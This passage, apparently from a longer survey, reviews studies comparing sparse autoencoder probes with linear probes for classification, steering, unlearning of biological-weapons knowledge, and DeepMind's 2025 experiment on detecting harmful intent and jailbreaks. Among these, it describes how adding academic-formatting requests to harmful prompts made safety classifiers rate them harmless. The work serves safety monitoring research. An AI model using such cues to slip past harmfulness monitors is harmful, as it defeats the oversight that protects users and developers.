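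The baseline was weaker than it looks, because max-pooling makes little sense unless each number means something on its own. Latents should meet that condition, but raw activations usually don't. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that both ways of combining tokens lose information. They suggested that attention-based pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token, might improve both kinds of classifier, but they did not try it.

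Their best result for SAEs was on data unlike the training data. They translated one synthetic test set into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64. On the translated set, the SAE classifier scored an AUROC of 0.96 and the probe scored 0.90, a larger gap than on the untranslated prompts. This was the kind of advantage the DeepMind team hoped for, though it came from a single dataset.

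More strangely, a classifier trained only on the residual, the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, did about as well as one trained on the latents or on the full activations. Bricken and colleagues did not investigate further, but guessed that shrinkage leaves a faint copy of each concept in the residual. If so, the residual may contain little that the latents lack. But the result also means that a good score for the latents does not show that the SAE has captured everything relevant.

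The latents were most useful for finding a flaw in the training data. One latent, which fired on instructions about academic formatting, pushed the classifier towards "harmless" because such instructions were more common in the harmless prompts. The researchers added three such requests, one at a time, to 300 harmful prompts. Both the SAE classifier and the probe rated almost all of the 900 altered prompts harmless. The researchers also tried phrases they had found by inspecting the raw activations, mostly polite thanks, but these fooled the classifiers far less often.

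### One hundred and thirteen datasets

One task cannot show whether SAEs help in general. In a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 binary classification datasets. Some tasks involved simple facts, such as whether an athlete plays basketball. Others required much harder judgments, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one statement follows from another. Nanda, the senior author, and Rajamanoharan, a coauthor, were both on the DeepMind team.

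The researchers expected SAE probes to lose when clean training data was plentiful, because an SAE discards some information. They hoped the probes would do better under harder conditions, such as scarce training data. With only twenty labelled examples, many directions in a space of thousands of dimensions will separate the two classes, and most of them will fail on new text. An SAE probe has far fewer such directions to choose from, so it should be less likely to pick one that fails.

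The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. The researchers took the last token's activations from layer 20, where the baselines did best. They gave the SAE probes either 16 or 128 latents. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

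Comparing the best SAE probe with the best baseline after seeing the test scores would have been unfair. Anyone who trains enough probes will find one that does well by luck. The researchers therefore imitated somebody who has to choose a method before seeing the test data, a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". Let $B$ be the set of baselines and $S$ the set of SAE probes. For any toolkit $T$, the practitioner picks the method with the best AUROC on validation data:

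$$m(T) = \arg\max_{p \in T} \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{val}}(p)$$

The value of adding SAE probes is then the change in the test score of whatever gets picked:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(m(B \cup S)\big) - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(m(B)\big)$$

This value can be negative. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner would pick the SAE probe and get a test score 0.02 lower. In the actual experiments under ordinary conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

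| Condition | What the researchers changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped at random | No meaningful gain at any level |
| Shifted data | Eight test sets altered after training | Often worse than logistic regression |

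The quiver test requires validation data that resembles the test data, so the researchers couldn't use it for noisy labels or shifted data. For those two conditions, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. They also repeated their core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

Shifted data is the condition closest to how a safety monitor would be used, since users will write things the developers never labelled. The researchers translated the test prompts for some of the eight datasets, and for others they altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English and not at all to the French.

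They also checked whether the SAE probes were relying on irrelevant latents. For three of the shifted tasks, they had OpenAI's o1 model rank the top eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the least relevant. On two tasks, cutting from eight latents to one raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than it had fallen when the data shifted. This suggests the main problem was that relevant latents were too narrow.

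The French failure contrasts with Bricken and colleagues' success with translated biology prompts. Their SAEs were trained on extra biology text, and their classifier could draw on many latents, so it depended less on any one of them still working after translation. Either difference might explain the contrasting results, but neither study tested their effects separately.

### Gains that disappeared with better baselines

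Kantamneni and colleagues tried max-pooling on 60 of their datasets to find out why SAEs did worse in their tests than in Anthropic's. Max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE probes.

Next, they gave the baseline a sensible way to use every token. If $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, an attention probe computes:

$$z = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

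The direction $v$ detects the concept, as in an ordinary linear probe, and the direction $q$ sets how much each token counts. Both are learned during training. When the comparison included these probes, and both the SAE probes and the baselines could use either pooling or the last token, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. This is still above 2.2%, so pooling may help SAE probes a little more than it helps the baselines. But more than half of the apparent gain had come from comparing a method that used the whole prompt with one that used only the last token.

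Simpler methods could also reproduce other promising SAE results. The output of a latent that detects ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not, and the latent was often right. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from the labels in a quarter of cases. The researchers first took the latent's detection of bad labels as a success for SAEs, then found that ordinary logistic regression also exposed them.

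In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, an SAE latent for full stops separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts happened to end in a full stop more often. The researchers could learn the same thing without an SAE by running their logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, where it responded most strongly to punctuation.

SAEs kept one advantage, on the mislabelled sentences in the CoLA experiment. There the single latent was more accurate than a 128-latent SAE probe, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. A classifier with only one latent has little capacity to learn the labellers' mistakes. But all three had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the latent must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled sentences.

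SAEs were also more convenient, because Neuronpedia, a public website, already had descriptions of the Gemma Scope latents, and because researchers could inspect each of the several latents used by an SAE probe separately. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that researchers should put as much effort into the baselines as into the SAEs, but they did not regard their paper as a verdict on the whole approach.

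That advice is relevant to *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), by Gallifant and colleagues, which reported that SAE classifiers beat baselines on safety-related datasets. The SAE classifiers used all the latents, recorded only as on or off, from several tokens, while the baselines used a single token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried recording latents as on or off in their own experiments, but it did not help significantly.

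### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection on two layers each of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat models. For each layer, it used 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept, and deliberately confusing texts in which a related word appeared with a different meaning. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept.

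To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions while trying to make it bring the concept into its answers. Another language model gave each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 0 gets 0 overall. This penalizes steering that is strong enough to make the text incoherent.

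| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a few added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference-in-means method takes the average activation on text with a concept, subtracts the average on text without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. This simple method beat the SAE at both tasks. Prompting, which needs no access to activations, beat every other method tested at steering.

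The two SAE rows show that much of the detection failure came from the latents' descriptions. When the researchers used labelled examples to pick the latent, the average AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the SAE often had a latent that detected the concept, but it was not the one whose description named the concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor automatic descriptions explained at least part of the SAEs' performance. The task was also easy enough that a classifier counting words scored 0.914, so the results may not apply to the abstract concepts that interested safety researchers.

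Better detection did not mean better steering for either SAE latents or linear probes. Linear probes were among the best detectors but also among the worst steering directions. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by distinguishing latents that respond to something in the input from latents that affect the output, and the same latent rarely does both. They amplified each latent on a neutral prompt, measured whether the model became more likely to produce the words associated with it, and discarded latents with little effect.

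With this filter, SAE steering on the 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in *AxBench*. In *AxBench*, LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580, and prompting about 1.07 at both layers. The filter accounts for only part of the gain, since Arad and colleagues' own runs without it scored 0.293 and 0.387. The comparison may also favor SAEs, because discarding a latent drops its concept from the average, while the other methods' scores cover all 500 concepts.

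*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the 50 best matches between tags and latents for each forum. Steering with these latents came close to LoRA on several forums but fell short of prompting. The follow-ups suggest that *AxBench* underestimated how well some latents steer. They don't change its practical advice, because someone who wants a model to talk about baseball can just prompt it to.

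### Removing dangerous knowledge

Prompting doesn't help a developer who wants a model to lose knowledge, since users could still ask for it. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from two small Gemma models. They tested the models on WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. The older model, Gemma 2B, got 44% right, but guessing alone would give 25%. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 for Gemma 2B.

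The researchers looked for latents that fired often on biology text and rarely on Wikipedia text. Setting such a latent to zero had no noticeable effect, so they had to force it to a negative value whenever it fired. For example, a latent for natural selection and adaptation fired on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When the latent was set to zero, the model still chose the right answer with a probability above 0.99. When it was set to about −20, the model chose a particular wrong answer, also with a probability above 0.99.

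That isn't quite forgetting, because a model that no longer knew the answer should spread its guesses. Farrell and colleagues were unsure which outcome was easier to achieve or more desirable. Their method also leaves the weights unchanged, so the knowledge remains in the model. The method might still be useful to a company that offers access to its model only through its own servers.

Farrell and colleagues compared their SAE method with RMU, which finetunes the weights to disrupt activations on dangerous text while preserving them elsewhere. On the newer model, Gemma 2 2B, both methods removed similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, though it seemed to do less damage to the prediction of ordinary web text. The researchers concluded that making the SAE method successful would require a large change to SAE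 training or to the way they intervened.

In one check, the researchers used the biology-related latents to detect biology, but pushed the activations along the directions of randomly chosen latents. On Gemma 2 2B this worked much less well than using the original directions, as expected if the directions mattered. On Gemma 2B it worked just as well, so the SAE may have acted there only as a detector that triggered some disruption, whatever its direction. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) later defended the general approach.

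### Removing a gender cue without labels for it

The most convincing case for SAEs came from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which predated most of these tests. It studied a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting either gender or profession, and it learned to rely on gender.

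Retraining on biographies of male nurses and female professors would fix this, but Marks and colleagues assumed the developer had none. Their method, SHIFT, first finds the SAE latents that most affect the classifier's output. A person then examines what each latent responds to and switches off those irrelevant to the profession. These judgements supply the missing information without anyone having to label new biographies.

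They tested SHIFT on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using balanced data with men and women in both professions:

| Method | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Switching off neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
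| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The second column measures how well the output predicts gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives profession accuracy for the worst-performing of the four groups (male nurses, female professors and so on). After SHIFT and retraining on the original biased data, the classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced data. Switching off neurons instead of latents worked much less well, even though the researchers chose the neurons for their effect on gender predictions.

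Many of the latents in the classifier's circuit just detect gendered pronouns or names, so the task can still be solved simply by deleting those words from the biographies. This baseline reportedly does well, but the comparison did not include it. SHIFT might still have an advantage when a cue is spread across a text's style or subject, where deleting words would not work, but the biography task does not test this.

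Researchers have kept using the test to compare methods with one another. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used SAEs specialised for rare concepts in SHIFT and reported a 12.5% increase in worst-group accuracy. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used the test to evaluate a different way of finding the relevant latents.

### Stopping a model from writing regular expressions

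In December 2024, Adam Karvonen and three colleagues reported that SAEs had beaten baselines on a real company's problem. The company used language models to write fuzz tests, which feed unusual inputs to a program to see whether it breaks. It did not want the tests to contain regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, but the models kept producing them. According to Marks, the company had already tried better prompts and used another model to rewrite the answers.

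Karvonen and his colleagues used SAE latents to detect when the model was about to use a regular expression and to steer it away. They compared this with detection and steering along directions from supervised probes, trained on labelled data they had assembled. The SAE method was better at preventing regular expressions and had fewer side effects. Marks thought this was, if true, the first known use of SAEs on a problem that arose in practice. Tilde Research reports on its *sieve coding* page that training the SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, on a billion tokens of code and code-related instructions, took about nine hours on one A100 chip.

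The sparse autoencoder's advantage probably depended on the shortage of good labelled data. Collecting that data seems to have been awkward but possible, and someone skilled at generating synthetic examples might have trained a better probe. A program could also have checked each generated line for regular expressions and rerun the model whenever it found one. This would have taken extra computation but would not have required the model's activations.

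### What SAEBench measures

All these studies judged existing SAEs. They could not say whether the new designs of 2024 had made SAEs more useful. *SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, on Gemma 2 2B and a smaller model, and scored them on eight measures. These fall into four groups:

| What an SAE should do | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|
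| Detect concepts | Classify text with very few latents; avoid absorption |
| Have readable latents | A language model describes a latent, then predicts which texts activate it |
| Preserve the activations | Insert the reconstruction and measure how well the model predicts text |
| Keep concepts apart | Unlearning, RAVEL and two tests based on SHIFT |

RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, the researchers try to make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The first SHIFT-based test switches off up to 500 latents to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier. The second switches off the latents for one class, which should worsen detection of that class only.

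Better reconstruction did not reliably predict better scores on the other tests. At equal sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs, but they did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, RAVEL and classification with few latents. Their advantage grew with size.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran their own classification tests on SAEs from the same collection, covering eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs scored slightly higher on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. The team also found that sparser SAEs, which have fewer active latents, made less accurate probes.

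The results partly support the view that SAE researchers spent much of 2024 improving the wrong metric. SAE designs could still get better, since Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed for a different target, improved on several measures. But most of these measures compare SAEs with one another, and *SAEBench* acknowledges that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several of its tasks.

### How well the tasks suited SAEs

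In most of these studies, researchers chose a concept first and then compared how well different tools found it. The same was true of DeepMind's March 2025 test on harmful requests and of Apollo's probes for deception. Datasets labelled for a known concept favour linear probes, and they can't test whether an SAE reveals concepts nobody thought to look for.

Even a perfect SAE might have lost some of the comparisons. A model probably has no single concept for headlines that made the front page. A linear probe can combine hundreds of weak clues, while an SAE probe can use only 16 or 128 latents. Kantamneni and colleagues accepted that even knowing the model's true concepts might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probing. They also used one layer for every task, which may have put SAE probes at a further disadvantage. A concept with its own latent at layer 12 could be spread over many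 by layer 20, which would hurt a probe limited to a few latents more than one that uses the full activations. Checking several layers would have been fairer, though it might not have changed the results much.

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in the answer, argues that the tests mostly used clean labels and data much like the training data. This is a fair criticism of *AxBench*, but less so of Kantamneni and colleagues, who tested noisy labels and shifted data. However, real labelling mistakes tend to follow patterns, unlike randomly flipped labels. A latent kept its advantage over logistic regression only on CoLA, where the mistakes were real.

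The studies are also not fully independent, because *AxBench*, the main unlearning comparison, *SAEBench* and most of the 113-dataset experiments used Gemma 2 models, often with the same Gemma Scope SAEs. A weakness in those SAEs would affect every study that used them. The replication on Llama makes this less of a worry for probing than for steering or unlearning.

None of this supports the more modest hope for SAEs, because developers who want to flag dangerous requests or control what a model writes usually know the concept in advance. Scarce labels alone can't explain the positive cases either, because SAE probes showed no overall advantage even with very few training examples. In SHIFT, a person looked at the latents and contributed a judgement that was not in the training data. The large probing study tested that kind of help only in a few small experiments, in which language models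 did most of the reading.

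## The DeepMind experiment on detecting harmful intent, March 2025

Meanwhile, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team was running its own comparison on a task similar to safety monitoring. The team used probes to detect, from a chat model's activations, whether a user wanted something harmful. Smith and colleagues published the results on 26 March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, an informal post of findings that the team did not think suited a paper.

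### Why the team chose harmful requests

The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious problems, they should already let somebody do something new. Smith and colleagues looked for a task that had an objective score, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might have an edge. Harmful requests were an old candidate. When DeepMind released the Gemma Scope SAEs in August 2024, Lieberum and colleagues listed practical problems on which they hoped others would test SAEs against fair baselines, and "detecting or fixing jailbreaks" came first. (A jailbreak is text that a user adds to a request to get an answer the model would normally refuse.)

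The team would have been encouraged even if the SAE probe had performed slightly worse than the baseline, provided it worked in a genuinely different way. Even a clear failure would provide a test for future SAEs, much as Farrell and colleagues' unlearning experiment had become part of *SAEBench*.

Smith and colleagues hoped that SAE probes would work well on unfamiliar prompts. They assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple logical combination of basic concepts. Some, such as danger or violence, would be part of what makes a request harmful, while others, such as phrasing typical of jailbreaks, would only correlate with harmful intent. If the SAE had a latent for each concept, a probe limited to a few latents would have to use the important ones and leave out accidental cues.

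Suppose a latent for danger ranks 95% of pairs of training prompts correctly, and each of a hundred formatting quirks ranks 52% of them correctly. A probe limited to one latent would use the danger latent. A dense probe, which can use every number in the activation, can combine danger with a small weight on each quirk. Using the quirks raises its score on the training data but may lower its score on prompts with different formatting.

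### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

The experiment used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, which Google had trained to chat with users. The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with ordinary, harmless instructions from Alpaca. The team labeled each prompt by the user's intent, so a harmful request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak worked and the model complied. A probe therefore could not succeed just by predicting refusals.

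To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to some harmful requests so that they would look less harmful. It also put some prompts, unchanged, inside instructions that made them harmless. One such prompt asks how many words a text contains and then quotes the text, which may be a harmful request. A probe that reacts to dangerous vocabulary would wrongly classify this prompt as harmful, even though the user is only asking for a word count.

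| | Training and validation | Out-of-distribution (OOD) test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench and Alpaca | AdvBench (harmful requests), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Role-play prompts and a string of characters found by automated search | Two prompts not used in training |
| Harmless rewordings | Count the words; ignore one item in a numbered list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |
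| Examples | 4,046 for training and 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

When the team had similar jailbreaks of different strengths, it used the weaker ones for training, which made the OOD test harder. The test also changed the sources, jailbreaks and rewordings all at once. This is realistic because a deployed monitor would face all three changes together, but researchers cannot tell from a single score which change hurts a probe.

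### Reading one token or the whole prompt

The team found its probes most reliable at layer 20, about halfway through the model's 42 layers. At that layer, it compared taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling) with reading one fixed token. The best fixed token was the marker that closes the user's turn, five positions before the start of the model's reply.

A probe at the end of the turn can work only if the model has carried the relevant information forward to that token. Max-pooling does not depend on this, but it may pick up an alarming phrase that the rest of the prompt makes harmless, as in the word-counting example.

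Max-pooling generally worked best, but only by a small margin, whereas it had helped considerably when Bricken and colleagues classified questions about biology. Smith and colleagues suggest that the chat model gathers information about a prompt's harmfulness at the last token of the user's turn, so a probe reading only that token would miss little. This is plausible because the model has to decide at about that point whether to refuse, and it would explain why the two teams' results differ.

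### The linear probe's near-perfect score

The linear probe achieved an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the OOD data. The perfect training score is unsurprising, since the probe had thousands of weights and about four thousand examples to fit. The OOD score is impressive because it means the probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 999 times in 1,000, even though the data included new jailbreaks and came from new sources.

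| Probe | Prompts like the training data | OOD prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | About 0.999 |
| Single SAE latent | Much worse, unable to fit the training data | Worse, though the best one came close in some cases after chat fine-tuning |
| Several SAE latents | Near perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | Lower by 0.002 or less | Lower by 0.048 |

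Smith and colleagues tried probes with between 2 and 50 latents. They write in their post's opening summary that a probe needs about 20 latents to fit the training set, but in their results that 5 or more largely close the gap to the linear probe, although a small gap generally remains. These statements may just reflect different standards for a good fit. Either way, one latent was too few and a modest number was enough for familiar prompts.

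Two methods of choosing the latents gave similar results, which makes a poor choice of latents a less likely reason for the SAE probes' failure. One method ranked latents by how much their average value differed between harmful and harmless training prompts, as Kantamneni and colleagues did. The other fitted a classifier with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero, and adjusted the penalty until about the desired number of latents remained. The team then refitted the classifier on those latents without the penalty, which would have shrunk the remaining weights.

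With enough latents, the sparse probes lost almost no accuracy on familiar prompts, but they did worse on out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts than a linear probe that could use every accidental cue in the data. The team had predicted that restricting a probe to a few latents would lower its accuracy somewhat on familiar prompts and improve it on OOD ones.

### Retraining the autoencoders on conversations

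The disappointing results might have been due to these particular SAEs. Gemma Scope included some SAEs for the chat model, but Lieberum and colleagues had trained them on the wrong kind of text. They had taken the same web documents and other pretraining text that they used for the ordinary SAEs, put each document in the chat format as if a user had sent it, and recorded the chat model's activations. The training data for these SAEs therefore included no activations from the model answering a user.

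In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base model, before any chat training, could reconstruct the chat model's activations with little damage to its predictions. These SAEs did less well on a more direct measure of reconstruction error. The researchers speculated that chat training mostly adjusts the strength of existing features and adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. If so, an SAE could preserve the model's predictions while missing the features that matter for handling a user's request.

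Another group had already seen something similar in a much smaller chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, SAEs trained on web text did not give a sparse, interpretable reconstruction of the direction that controls whether the model refuses. In that case, training a new SAE on chat data fixed the problem.

The DeepMind team tried this remedy both by training new SAEs only on chat data and by fine-tuning the Gemma Scope SAEs on it. The chat data included the model's own replies. Both methods improved the probes by about the same amount, so the team used fine-tuning, which was easier, for its main results. Probes that used a single latent improved significantly, which suggests that the fine-tuned SAEs came closer to capturing harmful intent in one latent. Probes that used several latents generally improved too, particularly on SAEs with a low L0. Overall, fine-tuning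 closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues then varied the recipe, and none of the changes made a clear difference to the probes:

- They started from the base model's SAEs or from the chat model's.
- They began fine-tuning before the original training had finished, to keep the total number of training steps the same.
- They reset a share of the latents to random values, in case all of them were already committed to other concepts and could not adapt.
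- They added the prompts used to train the probes to the SAE's own training data, sometimes repeatedly.

The last of these is the most surprising, because if an SAE lacked a good latent for harmful intent only because it was trained on too few harmful requests, training it on more of them should have helped. But Smith and colleagues warn that their setup may be very noisy and that a larger probing dataset might reveal differences between the recipes.

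SAEs with reset latents still gave better probes than the original SAEs, but their latents could score lower on automated measures of interpretability. The team suggests that the fine-tuning was too short to train the replacement latents as thoroughly as the ones they replaced.

The team weighted these interpretability scores by how often each latent fires. The usual method, a plain average over latents, can hide serious problems. For example, an SAE might have 9,900 latents that each fire on one token in 100,000 and score 0.9 for interpretability, plus 100 latents that each fire on one token in ten and score 0.1. The plain average is 0.89, but on a typical token about ten of the uninterpretable latents are active and rarely any of the others. Weighting by frequency gives 0.11, which is a much better description of what a researcher would see when looking at a sentence.

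DeepMind continued to use the fine-tuning method. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on each base model in the Gemma 3 family, then fine-tuned the SAEs on the chat version's replies to prompts from public datasets.

### How much the reconstruction loses

A probe limited to a few latents could fail because the SAE lost the relevant information, or because the information was spread over too many latents. To look for lost information, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the original activation $x$. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of the latents' directions $d_i$, so the probe computes:

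$$w \cdot \hat{x} + b = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + (w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + b)$$

This is effectively a linear classifier over all active latents, with weights constrained to come from a single direction $w$. It would be a poor tool for practitioners because it gives up the supposed benefit of using only a few readable latents. But it should do well if the SAE's only problem is that it spreads its representation of harmful intent across many latents.

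| Score lost by reading the reconstruction | Training | Test, same kind of prompts | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction was almost as good as the original on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. If the losses are in AUROC, like the linear probe's other scores, the share of pairs of harmful and harmless prompts ranked in the wrong order rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. Fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth of this loss, so it may have helped the sparse probes more by concentrating the concept in fewer latents than by restoring missing information.

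Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent. That is the simplest reading, but the reconstructions may instead preserve harmful intent in a weaker form while keeping some accidental cue at full strength. A probe trained on the reconstructions would then rely more on the cue, which would hurt its accuracy only once the cue stopped tracking harmful intent. One could check this by training a new probe on reconstructions of some of the OOD prompts and testing it on the rest. A score near 1.0 would mean that the information had survived.

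### The question-mark latent

The SAEs did help the team find a mistake in its data. In an early version of the experiment, Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated Alpaca from HarmBench. One of these seemed to respond to question marks. When they checked the prompts, they found that only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. The datasets also differed in other ways that a probe could detect, such as whether prompts ended in brackets.

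A cue like this can make a bad classifier look good. Suppose 40% of the harmless prompts are questions and none of the harmful ones are. A classifier that checks only for a question mark ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one in 40% of pairs and ties in the other 60%, so its AUROC is 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7. If harmful and harmless prompts in another dataset are equally likely to be questions, its AUROC there is 0.5, the same as guessing.

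The team removed the formatting differences before running the experiments it reports. This presumably helped the linear probe, which would otherwise have learned to use the question marks too and done worse on OOD prompts. An SAE had revealed the differences, so Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data by hand. But they think other methods could have found it with more time, since Kantamneni and colleagues had exposed similar flaws by looking at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe.

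The episode also undermines the assumption behind the team's prediction, that a probe restricted to a few latents would have no room for accidental cues. The question-mark cue had its own latent, which was among the best at separating the training data, so a sparse probe would probably have selected it. A person protected the experiment by seeing what the latent meant and realising that it had nothing to do with harm.

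Because the flaw was in the prompts rather than in Gemma, a developer could also check a dataset with Gemma 2 and its free SAEs before training a probe on a larger model that has no SAEs. This would avoid the cost of training SAEs for the larger model.

### Four possible explanations

Smith and colleagues distinguish three things that a probe can learn from its training set. Noise holds only for the training examples. A spurious correlation also holds for new prompts of the same kind, but not for other kinds. The true signal holds for all kinds of prompts. The SAE probes and the linear probe both did almost perfectly on new prompts of the familiar kind, so noise was not the problem. The SAE probes must have relied more on spurious correlations than the linear probe did, and the team offers four possible reasons.

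One possible explanation is that harmful intent, as the datasets define it, is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. In that case, sparse probes would perform poorly even with a perfect SAE. Similarly, a perfect latent for law could not by itself detect "formal text" if that category included computer code. A linear probe could still detect harmful intent by combining many partly relevant concepts.

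Another possibility is that harmful intent is a simple combination of concepts, but the SAE has not learned those concepts cleanly. Absorption would have this effect, because a sparse probe could fit the training data using a latent for violence and then fail on new prompts where a more specific latent activates instead.

The SAE may also lack latents for some of the features that make up harmful intent, which would force the probe to approximate them with other latents. This explanation best fits the drop in performance when a probe reads the SAE's reconstruction, because a probe with access to all the latents should be able to detect a concept that is only spread across many of them. Adding harmful prompts to the SAE's training data did not help, which suggests that more examples alone may not be enough to capture any missing features.

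Finally, the SAE may represent spurious cues as well as it does the true signal. Sparsity would then not help the probe favor the true signal, as the question-mark latent illustrates. A person could fix this by removing the irrelevant latents before training the probe. Smith and colleagues point out that they had in effect already done this by cleaning the data, and the gap remained. Pruning latents had also brought only modest gains in Kantamneni and colleagues' trials.

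Only the first explanation would count against SAEs in principle, because better training could not help. If the SAE learns its concepts badly or misses some, the method may just be immature. If spurious latents are the cause, SAE probes could be useful when combined with human judgement. The team guessed that several of these causes contributed and found it hard to draw a clear conclusion.

The first explanation has two versions. One is that the method has a serious limitation, because even when it works perfectly it cannot isolate things safety teams want to detect, such as harmful intent. The other is that harmful intent is a fuzzy category that depends on the values of whoever wrote the labelling rules, so there is no reason to expect a model to have a neat concept for it. Smith and colleagues note that the linear probe's success makes the second version less likely. A probe trained on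 one group's idea of harm should not transfer almost perfectly to prompts that other people collected, unless they largely agreed on what counts as harmful.

A later experiment hints that the model has a concept close to harmful intent but distinct from it. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers trained one probe on latents that mediate refusal and another, dense probe on the full activations, using plainly harmful and plainly harmless prompts. They then tested both on successful jailbreaks. They wanted a probe to class these prompts as harmless, because the model had not refused them. The dense probe still classed them as harmful, which the researchers considered overfitting. That answer would have been correct under DeepMind's labels, which follow the user's intent regardless of what the model does. Whether a dense probe generalises well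 can thus depend on which of two closely related concepts the experimenter wants it to detect.

Smith and colleagues were later no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. This doubt makes the experiment a weaker test of whether SAEs find a model's real concepts. It is a better test of whether current SAEs help with a task that matters to developers, because the answer to that question does not depend on what explains the result.

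### One model and a baseline with no room above it

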